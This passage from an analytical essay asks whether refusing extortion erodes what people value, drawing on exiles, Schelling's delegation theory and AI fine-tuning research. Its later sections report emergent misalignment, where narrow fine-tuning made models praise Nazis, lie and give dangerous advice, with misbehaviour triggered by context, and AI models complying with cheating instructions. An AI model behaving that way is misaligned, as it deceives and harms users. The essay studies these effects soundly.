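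Even that kind of erosion was not always permanent. When the Syrian and Libyan governments started killing peaceful protesters in 2011, interviewees who had kept quiet for years began to speak out, and some came to see their silence as selfish. The study included them because they became active, so we can't tell from their interviews how many others had stopped caring. When the Syrian government regained control, many exile communities fell silent again. Refugees in Germany and Sweden were afraid to testify about crimes by former officials because of what might happen to their families.

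**Cutting ties.** Moss and colleagues group cutting ties with signalling and self-censorship, as ways exiles balance their principles against protecting their relatives. A son might stop calling his mother so that the police have less reason to visit her. He would be silent because he cares about her, and an extortionist who mistook that for indifference would underestimate how much pressure he could still feel. Long separation may still weaken a relationship, and Moss and colleagues report that travel bans put families under severe strain, but a strained relationship can matter a great deal to both people in it.

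Abdullah el-Sherif, an Egyptian critic with a large following on YouTube, continued his work after the authorities jailed his brothers and forced his father to denounce him on television. He reasoned that he couldn't trust the government to leave his family alone if he stopped. An Iranian editor said his colleagues persisted for a similar reason: if they stepped back, the authorities would know they had found a weak spot and would push further. Both explanations rest on doubt that giving in would bring safety, and neither depends on caring less about the people under threat.

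El-Sherif's feelings had not gone away either. He said he had lost his appetite and felt terrible, while his parents kept phoning in tears to ask him to quit. Other activists who carried on described guilt and stress, and some wondered whether they should stop. These people refused to give in while still caring, which can be very painful.

Human hostages, unlike forests, can form a view of the person who refuses to give in. Relatives sometimes eased an exiled activist's guilt by giving permission to speak. Without it, the activist risked their anger and could end up cut off from them. A government can therefore damage the relationship by turning relatives against the exile, even if the exile never cares less about them.

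### Threats that backfire

The interviews contain evidence that coercion can make people more determined. Imprisonment and torture strengthened one Egyptian human rights defender's commitment to opposing the government after he left. When the authorities arrested his father, he refused his family's pleas to stop and vowed to tell German politicians and journalists everything. This eased the pressure on his relatives for a time, but the pressure increased again after he took part in public events and met European officials.

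In his case and in that of the Syrians and Libyans who spoke out in 2011, torture or the killing of protesters, not specifically a threat to a relative, strengthened commitment to a political cause. The interviews therefore support the idea that cruelty can provoke resistance better than the idea that threatening a hostage makes the target love the hostage more. Greater commitment to the cause can even make an exile readier to refuse a demand and accept the danger to the family.

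This evidence shows little sign that exiles came to value their relatives less. Mainly their behavior changed, and those who carried on often felt worse. But few people would tell an interviewer that they had stopped caring about their mother, and some might not admit it to themselves. The evidence is consistent with exiles staying attached to their relatives under pressure, but it can't rule out a slow loss of attachment that people don't notice or report.

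### Giving up on privacy

Someone who has already had four notices that their address and date of birth were stolen may throw the fifth away unread. That doesn't necessarily mean they no longer value privacy.

Privacy researchers use the word *resignation* for a different state, in which people want control over their personal information but no longer expect to have it. Resigned people and indifferent people may behave the same way when the notice arrives. They should behave differently if offered cheap protection that works, because resigned people would still want it. Researchers who asked only whether people had taken precautions would count both groups as indifferent, so they also need to ask what people would choose if they believed the choice could make a difference.

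Repeated breaches can also weaken a threat because the information may already be public. If a thief threatens to publish an address that is already all over the internet, carrying out the threat would do little further harm. As with a backup, the victim has less to lose, but may guard any remaining secrets as closely as before.

The payment figures can't show which of these is happening. The 2025 rates from Chainalysis and from S-RM and FGS cover ransomware in general, not only payments to keep stolen data from being released. Coveware's estimate for CL0P's 2021 campaign covers only data theft, but it measures whether victims paid, not how much they valued privacy. A victim today who can find out what was stolen, or who doubts that a thief will delete every copy, has a good reason to refuse to pay without valuing privacy any less.

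The victim who decides whether to pay is also usually a company, but much of the stolen information may belong to its customers or employees. They may care a great deal about it and never hear about the negotiation. The company's refusal to pay reflects its own expected losses, which may be far smaller than theirs.

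## What follows when an owner sends a delegate who cares less?

A company that bargains over its customers' stolen data is in a sense their delegate, and it may care much less about the data than they do. The customers didn't choose the company for that reason, but an owner who expects extortion might deliberately choose a delegate who cares less. Of the three ways to care less, this looks the most attractive, because the owner can still love the forest while someone less attached to it answers the threats.

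Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000. A true claim is easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer might try to make his claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business. He would then get the house for $16,000, but it would be worth $4,000 less to him, so he would have gained nothing. An owner who trains itself out of loving a forest has the same problem.

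The buyer does better by making a binding bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The house is still worth $20,000 to him. As long as the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. The buyer can give the agent instructions that the seller can see and nobody can change in time, or he can pick an agent with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a car insurer can threaten to sue more believably than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation for the next accident. The insurer has different incentives from the driver, but it doesn't care less about anything in particular.

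### A worked example

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller can supply it for 20. They split the difference, so the price is 60 and each gains 40. Now the buyer sends a delegate who values the good at only 60 and has full authority to accept or refuse. The delegate and the seller also split the difference, so the price falls to 40. The buyer still values the good at 100 and now gains 60.

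A delegate with a valuation of *d* pays (*d* + 20)/2, which leaves the buyer with a gain of

$$100 - \frac{d + 20}{2} = 90 - \frac{d}{2}$$

The less the delegate cares, the more the buyer gains, until the delegate's valuation falls to 20 and the buyer gains 80. At 19, no price suits both the delegate and the seller, so there is no deal and the buyer loses everything that was at stake.

A buyer who doesn't know the seller's exact cost should err toward a delegate who values the good more. If the seller's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 40, a delegate who values the good at 20 makes a deal only half the time and earns the buyer 40 on average. A delegate who values it at 40 always makes a deal and earns the buyer 65 on average. Either delegate is better than bargaining in person, which would earn the buyer 35 on average.

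The seller can play the same trick by sending a hard bargainer who treats the cost as 80. With the original cost of 20, there are four possible meetings:

| Who bargains for the buyer | Who bargains for the seller | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer (100) | The seller (20) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| A delegate (60) | The seller (20) | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| The buyer (100) | A hard bargainer (80) | 90 | 10 | 70 |
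| A delegate (60) | A hard bargainer (80) | No deal | 0 | 0 |

Each side wants to be the only one with a tough delegate. Once the seller has visibly appointed his, the buyer does better to negotiate in person and get 10 than to send a delegate and get nothing. So whoever appoints first has the advantage.

If the buyer and seller appoint at the same time, they can easily both send delegates, and the talks then fail. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, the buyer sends a delegate 60% of the time and the seller two-thirds of the time, so talks fail 40% of the time. The two sides gain 20 and 28 on average, compared with the 40 each they could have had by bargaining in person. Schelling described the same danger when two people mail each other binding offers, neither knowing that the other has already signed.

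The buyer also gains nothing from a delegate whose valuation is secret. A seller who thinks the delegate values the good at 100 will hold out for 60. A delegate who values it at 59 will refuse, and the buyer will lose a deal that would have been worth 40 to him.

### When a refusal can burn the forest

A failed sale leaves both sides where they started. When an owner's delegate refuses an extortionist, something the owner loves may burn.

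In the forest model, where a threat costs the rival 10, a delegate who values each forest at 19 isn't worth threatening, as long as the rival can see that valuation. The owner still values each forest at 100, so it rejects the timber company's offer of 20 and pays for the beetle treatment. Delegation therefore avoids the worst side effects of an owner changing its own values, if the delegate handles only threats.

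The rival can send a delegate of its own. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, mentions the use of "thugs and sadists" to collect extortion money as a common way to make a threat believable. They would carry out a threat that had already failed, even if their employer might not. If the rival's enforcer is certain to burn any forest after a refusal, the owner's delegate becomes worth threatening again, and the owner needs a delegate who values each forest at less than 10. If each side appoints its delegate without seeing the other's choice, the owner's delegate refuses and the enforcer is certain to burn the forest.

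The appointment also has to bind the owner. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house can find the third party to the buyer's bet and offer a small sum to cancel it. An extortionist can likewise bypass the delegate and approach the owner, who still cares and would pay up to 50 to save a forest. The owner will be strongly tempted to sack the delegate after the first fire. Suppose the owner does so after two refusals. Those refusals cost the extortionist 20, but it can then make a profit of 40 on each of the other eight forests, or 320 in all.

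A perfectly obedient AI system is a poor delegate for resisting extortion, because its owner can overrule it at any moment and the rival knows that. The owner could order the system to ignore later orders about threats, but would then be stuck with its refusals even after misjudging the rival.

### Outsiders who can't be reached

Schelling's book contains historical cases of detached agents. State troops stopped the Detroit race riot of 1943 after local police had failed to. Federal troops in Little Rock, Arkansas, may have been harder to intimidate than the local police, and governments have used Moors, Sikhs and other foreign-language troops against local uprisings.

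Schelling explains these cases mostly in terms of communication, though they look like examples of rulers choosing people who care less. Local police have to live among the rioters when the trouble is over, so a rioter can threaten them with just a look. Outsiders will soon leave, don't know the local signals and may not understand what people are shouting at them. He adds that they need to look as though no messages are getting through, since a rioter who thinks a threat has been understood may feel obliged to carry it out. He gives these cases as illustrations and doesn't test his explanation against others, such as the state troops being better armed.

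Troops with no ties to a town are harder to intimidate by threatening it, but they probably also have less reason to be careful with it, which puts its residents at greater risk.

An owner may get some of the same protection by limiting what the delegate can do, without changing what it cares about. Schelling mentions lorries with a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by frightening a driver who can't open the doors, however much the driver wants to live. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars can't respond to a threat about some other tariff, so the other side has less reason to make one. These arrangements help against threats meant to win a concession, but not if a rival can take the same threat to someone with more authority.

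### Green voters and less green negotiators

Economists have worked out what happens to the environment when voters in every country elect politicians who care less about it than the voters do. In this example, the voters are the owners, and the politicians are the delegates who negotiate with other countries over pollution that crosses borders.

A negotiator who has little to gain from cleaner air can hold out until the other country offers to make more of the emissions cuts. Voters who want clean air therefore have a reason to elect someone who cares less about it than they do. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) found in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* that this incentive can ruin the treaty. In the extreme case of global pollution, the elected politicians ignore the environment and their agreement achieves nothing.

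Buchholz and colleagues found that when governments can't negotiate and each sets its own policy, the elected politicians can be greener, environmental damage can be lower, and the median voter (the one in the middle of the range of opinion) can be better off. In such cases, the chance to bargain does harm because it gives voters a reason to elect politicians who don't share their concerns.

The problem can remain even without negotiations. Siqueira (2003), in *International externalities, strategic interaction, and domestic politics*, considered countries that independently tax the consumption of polluting goods. When pollution crosses the border in both directions, letting elected policymakers choose the tax can leave the median voter worse off than no delegation would.

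The treaty doesn't always collapse, either. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* models two countries that differ from each other and can't make side payments. Voters in one elect a government greener than the median voter, while voters in the other elect one that is less green. Pollution is still lower under the treaty than it would be without cooperation. So the finding that the treaty is totally ineffective depends on particular assumptions about the countries and the pollution.

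These mathematical models assume that voters think several moves ahead, but someone who votes for a less green candidate may just prefer that candidate's tax policy. Still, elections suit the strategy unusually well because candidates have public records and voters usually can't replace a government in the middle of a negotiation. An owner who appoints a delegate privately and can dismiss it by sending a message lacks both advantages.

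The voters in these models want clean air as much at the end as they did at the start, so there is no value erosion. But in the worst case, the air is as dirty as it would be if people who didn't care had chosen the negotiators. Similarly, an owner could lose most of what it cares about without caring any less.

### When it pays to send an enthusiast

Sending someone who cares less doesn't always help. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, observes that researchers disagreed about whom voters should send. Bargaining researchers, following Schelling, expected voters to choose delegates who are in no hurry to agree. Some researchers who study legislatures expected voters to choose delegates who are eager to agree, because a majority coalition tends to recruit the members who are easiest to please.

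Harstad's model includes both considerations. Many districts must decide whether to carry out a public project and who pays whom. Each district first chooses a delegate, who may value the project more or less than the district does. A randomly chosen delegate then forms a coalition just large enough to pass the measure, recruiting those who value the project most because they need the least compensation. The coalition's members share the gains from the project and the revenue from a tax on everyone they left out.

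A reluctant delegate gets better terms if the coalition includes him, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be included. Which matters more depends on the voting rule. Suppose there are 100 districts and the coalition can take 1 unit from each district outside it. If a measure needs 51 votes, there are 49 outsiders, and each insider gets about 0.96. If it needs 95 votes, there are only five outsiders, and each insider gets about 0.05. (This ignores the extra share that goes to the delegate who assembles the coalition.) Being inside is worth much more when 51 votes are enough, so districts send enthusiastic delegates. As the requirement approaches unanimity, they send reluctant ones.

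If districts sent delegates who shared their views, unanimity would be the best rule in this model, because everyone's costs would count in the decision. But when districts strategically send reluctant delegates, those delegates turn down worthwhile projects, so the best rule requires fewer votes. In the published version, Harstad (2010) adds that weak protection for minorities also encourages districts to send enthusiasts, presumably because being left out is then worse for a district.

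Harstad suggests that the European Union arguably fits this pattern. Its Council, which typically needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for resisting change more than the Commission or the Parliament, which decide by simple majority. But a body made up of national governments might be cautious for plenty of other reasons. Harstad also assumes that everyone can observe what each delegate wants, which a coalition would need to know to recruit enthusiasts.

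Extortion between one owner and one rival resembles a vote that must be unanimous, since either side can block a deal, and this favours sending a reluctant delegate. The incentive could reverse if owners need allies, as in Emerson's remedy, where weaker parties band together. Owners forming a league to protect each other's forests would have good reason to prefer partners whose delegates cared about forests. An owner who chose a delegate for being unmoved by extortionists might therefore be left without allies against them.

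### What people tell machines to do

The theory describes what a shrewd owner would do. Experimenters have also studied what ordinary people do when a machine acts for them, and their results seem to conflict with each other.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it. The fair share was 2 units every round, but each player would prefer the others to give more.

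When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. In another version, each person chose one of five simple programs to play all ten rounds for them, and 13 of 15 groups succeeded. The programs were labeled only with letters, so nobody could choose one because its name sounded generous. In a third version, people set the rules for their own program, such as how much to give when the others had given too little, and 7 of 8 groups succeeded. Groups of three people and three programs did about as well as people alone, with 11 of 16 succeeding.

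These samples are small, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. But people less often chose the program that never gave anything, and more often chose the one that always gave the maximum, than a model based on earlier human play predicted. Only about 8% of those who set their own rules made a program that never gave.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation helped because it committed people to a plan. Someone who has already chosen a program can't stop contributing in round six for fear that the others will let the group down. They cite earlier work by de Melo and colleagues, who also found more cooperation when people programmed machines to act for them. In another experiment, de Melo found that people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, and also when they just wrote down in advance what they would do in every possible situation. This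 suggests that the benefit comes from deciding ahead of time, and that the machine itself may matter little.

In Schelling's examples, binding yourself lets you take more from the other side, but in this game it makes you a more reliable partner, because everybody loses if the fund falls short. Bargaining over a price is closer to extortion, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite several studies in which people designed programs to negotiate or trade for them, and made the programs more selfish than people usually are when dealing with each other directly. They also cite an experiment on dividing money, in which people who could choose a human delegate tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

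Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on cheating. In the simplest, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others gave a machine instructions in one of three ways, and the share who were honest varied enormously:

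| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave almost the same percentages, even though participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how explicit people's instructions had to be. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, while someone who turns a dial two notches towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

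People who wrote instructions in ordinary language didn't ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked human agents to, but the machines complied far more often. When the instructions called for full cheating, three of the four AI models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. In the die-roll task and a similar one about tax, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions, although they earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions worked best at stopping the machines. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their makers have since replaced all four, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems.

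Köbis and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to Schelling's idea of picking an agent for its character. People looked at how agents had reported past die rolls and chose one to act for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to, because people in both seem to have chosen delegates that suited the payoffs. In the disaster game, a selfish program could make its owner lose everything, while in the die-roll task a dishonest one earned its owner a few more cents. Extortion has features of both, because a delegate who cares less may save the owner money but can also lose the forest.

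Lying about a die roll is also different from not caring about something you love, and nobody in these experiments had anything precious at stake. The dial result is still worrying for someone who owns a forest. An owner who would never say "let it burn" might well set a delegate to give a little more weight to protecting the estate's finances, without asking what it would do when a threat came. Köbis and colleagues asked participants many questions about their moral feelings after delegating, but found no clear pattern in the answers.

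Most people in both projects said they would rather do the task themselves next time. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said so, and the preference was strongest among those who had been honest. In the disaster game, people were more willing to delegate again if they had set the program's rules themselves.

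## Can an AI delegate be indifferent in bargaining and nowhere else?

Sending a delegate who cares less erodes the owner's values only if the delegate's indifference spreads beyond bargaining. With an AI delegate, that could happen in training, if a model that learns to be indifferent to threats becomes callous in general. Another AI system could also see the delegate's refusals and conclude that the owner never cared much about forests. Or the delegate could end up running more and more of the estate.

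### Training that spreads

Fine-tuning means training a language model further, after its main training, on a smaller set of examples, often a few thousand requests paired with the replies the trainer wants. Each example adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the wanted reply more likely. An owner could make a delegate this way by pairing several thousand threats with calm refusals. But the same weights also produce the model's answers about beetles and timber sales, so the training could change those answers too.

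In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply. Every reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

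It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked those questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

The original experiment had two controls. In one, the same requests were answered with secure code. In the other, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second was harmless because giving a teacher the code she asked for doesn't imply bad intentions.

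If that is right, an owner should care a great deal about how the training examples present a refusal. "We won't pay, because paying brings more threats" and "let it burn" are both refusals to pay, but the first is compatible with loving the forest, and a model trained on it might stay kind elsewhere. Inoffensive examples don't guarantee that, though. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found some emergent misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

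### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that the model learns a character more than a task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder to break that activity into about 2.1 million separate features. Turning up one especially influential feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same broad effect as fine-tuning on bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the training uses something already in the model.

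A model could in principle learn to write bad code without changing its other behavior. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found such a narrow solution, but only by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment, which fitted the examples better and was more stable. So a delegate that is indifferent only in bargaining may well be possible, but we shouldn't expect ordinary fine-tuning to produce one.

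*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the finding closest to a model caring less. Its misaligned models gave bad answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features connected with empathetic language and responding to a crisis. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with good or bad behavior. The results show concern falling when a model learns to do harm, but not whether a model that learns to care less would start doing harm.

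### How solid the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two showed it in both training runs. They were the biggest models in the largest families, each with more than 200 billion parameters. The models also learned to write insecure code well before they misbehaved in other ways. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the broader misbehavior while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

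Claims that the damage is easy to reverse look less certain. Wang and colleagues report that 200 benign examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated good and bad financial advice in a smaller model. At first, the model recovered after about 40 good examples and resisted later bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the recovered model could be damaged again.

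Though broad, the spread is also uneven across questions, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight open models on eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. They found that models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways.

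Indifference to a hostage is not among those eight behaviors. No one in these experiments trained a model to be unmoved by threats against something its owner loves and then checked how the model treated that thing when no one was threatening it.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) come nearest to testing this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, where training a model on games about payoffs changed its answers about life and death. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of economic games solved for a purely self-interested player, then asked it about other things, including self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. The original GPT-4o consistently put others ahead of itself. The self-interested model still endorsed saving more lives, but it became less willing to buy such a car when family members were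 at risk.

The change looked like self-interest rather than malice, though. In a pricing game with a prompt that hinted at collusion, the self-interested model charged less than the original GPT-4o. If indifference to forests spread in the same way, the delegate would stop paying for beetle treatment rather than start praising dictators. The missed treatment would be harder to notice and still bad for this owner.

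### Keeping the training narrow

One way to contain the spread is to name the unwanted trait in the prompt during training, which Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. In their simplest test, every training reply was in Spanish and in capital letters. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the examples and removed it after training. The model then answered in English, in capital letters. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

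The same method worked when a model was trained to write insecure code. With an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned to write flawed code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. An owner could likewise tell the delegate during training that it doesn't care about forests, in the hope that it would learn the refusals without becoming indifferent to forests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an added set of weights that already has the unwanted trait and is attached while the model learns the task.

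Dubiński and colleagues found that several of these remedies make a model look fine on ordinary questions but leave bad behavior that returns when a question resembles the training examples. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

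The pattern held for code. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code almost never misbehaved on plain questions, but it did so 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as program text. For a model trained only on insecure code, further training on 10,000 examples of good conduct reduced the rate to 0.41% with that formatting instruction and almost zero without it. Even the teaching control caused more misalignment than it had first seemed to. GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were set in a classroom, although GPT-4o hardly ever did.

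In one sense, a delegate's owner wants indifference that only extortion triggers. The fishing trip shows why that is hard, since the model learned a trigger much broader than poisonous recipes. A forester might write, "Pay 20 by Friday or the beetles will kill the oaks." That letter has a price, a deadline and a warning, so a delegate might mistake it for a ransom note and throw it out. Tests on ordinary questions would miss this. The owner would have to test with harmless letters that resemble threats, or use a separate step to detect threats first, which had the fewest side effects when Oesterheld and colleagues tried it with surrogate goals.

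Much of this evidence comes from older models, but newer ones aren't obviously safer, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible.

### When a refusal looks like indifference

Using a separate AI system to run the estate would keep the delegate's training from affecting how the beetles are cared for. But the estate's system would still have to learn what the owner wants. One way is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes the owner's choices and infers a reward function, a score for how much the owner wants each outcome.

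Suppose the rival demands 40 to spare a forest and the owner refuses as a matter of policy, although it loses 50 on average by refusing. A system that assumes people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes, will treat the refusal as a mistake or as evidence that the forest is worth less to the owner than the system had estimated.

Suppose the owner's system starts out 90% sure that the owner cares, and expects a caring owner to refuse by mistake a quarter of the time and an indifferent owner always to refuse. It is 69% sure that the owner cares after one refusal, 36% after two, and 12% after three. It might then sell the remaining forests to the timber company for 20 each, believing that this serves the owner well. The same mistake by a rival would help the owner by ending the threats, but when the owner's own system makes it, the owner loses forests it still cares about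 as much as before.

The obvious fix is to let the system consider that the owner might care and still refuse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this opens a larger problem. They split behavior into a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which is how the person turns wants into choices. Together they produce a policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation:

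$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees the policy π and has to recover the reward function *R*. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs π. So any set of wants fits any behavior. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy perfectly.

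Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual rule of preferring the simplest explanation would favor absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The owner might want nothing at all and act by rote. It might want, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Or it might want the opposite, and so always pick the option it likes least. All three explanations are easy to build from the behavior itself, whereas a realistic account of human wants and biases takes a longer program.

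Every sensible explanation of an owner's choices also has an opposite one of about the same length. An owner who hates forests and is reliably wrong about how to get rid of them makes the same choices as one who loves forests and looks after them. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. The paper concludes that the system needs normative assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which it can't get from observation alone.

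In practice, people make such assumptions all the time, and with them the problem becomes manageable. Let the system consider just two hypotheses about the owner, "does not care" and "cares but never pays extortionists", and begin undecided between them. With invented but plausible probabilities, different kinds of evidence move it like this:

| What the system observes | Chance if the owner does not care | Chance if the owner cares but never pays | Resulting belief that the owner cares |
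|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses one ransom demand | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Refuses ten ransom demands | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Says in private that it loves the forests | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| Pays 20 to treat beetles | 5% | 90% | 95% |
| Pays 40 to protect a forest from lightning | 5% | 80% | 94% |

The system can't learn which kind of owner it has from refusals, however many there are, because both kinds always refuse. It can learn a lot from what the owner spends when no one is making threats. The lightning case is the cleanest comparison if the risk of fire is the same 0.5, because the forest, the odds and the price then match the ransom case and only the extortionist is missing.

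Owners' statements are weaker evidence, since they take little effort to make and a threatened owner has a reason to claim in public that it doesn't care. Statements made in private, or before the threats began, are more reliable. The drawback of peacetime spending is that the rival can see it too. That does little harm if the rival believes that the owner never pays, but it invites threats if the rival has doubts.

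Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to every row of the table, because paying for beetle treatment and speaking are both behavior. The table can distinguish the two hypotheses only because both assume that the owner acts sensibly when nobody is threatening it. An owner who dislikes forests but compulsively pays to save them would also fit all five rows, though hardly anyone would believe in such an owner.

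So the designer has to build the assumption in. The simplest way is to treat choices made under threat as evidence about the owner's policy on threats, and to learn what the owner values from everything else. This requires a reliable way to recognise threats and plenty of choices made without them. Even then the learning may fail. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tested whether a language model could learn people's attitudes to risk from their choices and then advise them on new ones. The model learned some kinds of preferences reliably but persistently failed on others.

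A wrong estimate could also change how much the owner cares. If the system gives the forest low priority, the owner sees fewer reports about it, has fewer occasions to care, and may slowly come to care as little as the system estimated. No experiment seems to have tested this.

### How the delegate's job grows

Even if the training stays narrow and nobody misreads the refusals, the delegate can do damage if it is given more decisions to make. Many decisions affect how well the estate withstands threats, including where to cut firebreaks, how many guards to hire and which land to sell. It seems sensible to give these to the delegate because it knows the rival best. Suppose a firebreak costs 15 and lowers the chance of losing a forest by 30 percentage points. An owner who values the forest at 100 should build it, since the benefit is worth 30. But a delegate that values the forest at 19 will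 turn it down, because it counts the benefit as only 5.70. The estate then protects its forests as if they mattered less, although nobody decided that they should.

The owner can limit what the delegate decides, how long it serves and who checks its work. Each limit may weaken the owner's bargaining position, some more than others.

**Mandate.** The delegate could answer threats and do nothing else. A rival would then have a reason to disguise its threats, perhaps by offering a "fire protection contract" for 40. If the offer counts as ordinary business, it goes to the owner, who would pay up to 50. Having the delegate handle everything the rival proposes would prevent this, but the delegate would then also refuse honest offers, such as a shared fire crew that costs 15 and is worth 30 to the owner. One workable test is whether the harm would still exist without the rival. Under this test,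 offers to protect against beetles or lightning go to the owner, and an offer to protect against the rival's own arson goes to the delegate. Someone other than the delegate should apply the test, and the rival will try to convince them that its threats are ordinary business.

**Duration.** A fixed term stops small extensions of the delegate's authority from piling up, but a patient rival can wait for it to end. If the owner takes over after a year, a rival that discounts the future at 5% a year loses only about 2 of the 40 it could make on each forest. The owner can prevent this by appointing the next delegate before the first one's term ends. The successor would be just as unmoved by threats, but would start again from the original mandate. The owner then keeps nearly all its bargaining strength, but gives up the chance to take charge itself.

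A fixed term also works better if the delegate doesn't try to prolong it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agents moved around small grid worlds and were rewarded for choosing evenly among the available lengths and for doing well at whichever length they got. They came close to the best possible score on both. This is encouraging for more than fixed terms, because the agents learned to be indifferent about one thing while staying useful at the rest. But a grid world is much simpler than an estate threatened by a rival.

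If the owner can reverse a refusal before the deadline, the delegate's position is weaker even if the owner seldom does so. Suppose a threat costs the rival 1 to make and the rival demands 50. The rival profits on average if the owner overrules the delegate more than one time in fifty. Reviewing refusals after the deadline is safer, but only if the owner won't replace the delegate over them.

The owner can leave the delegate's refusals alone and check the rest of its work as closely as it likes. The owner loses almost no bargaining strength this way, because the rival gains no leverage when the owner corrects a decision about beetles.

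## What happens to a community that writes off its hostages?

A community can write off its hostages without a delegate or any training, just by deciding not to pay. Communities have done this for more than two thousand years, so their history is a rough test of the erosion argument. If refusing to pay for captives leads people to value them less, some of these communities should have stopped caring about their own people.

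A refusal alone doesn't show whether people care, so for each case we need to know what the rule was, what reason people gave for it, whether they kept to it, and what happened to their concern for the captives.

### Rome after Cannae

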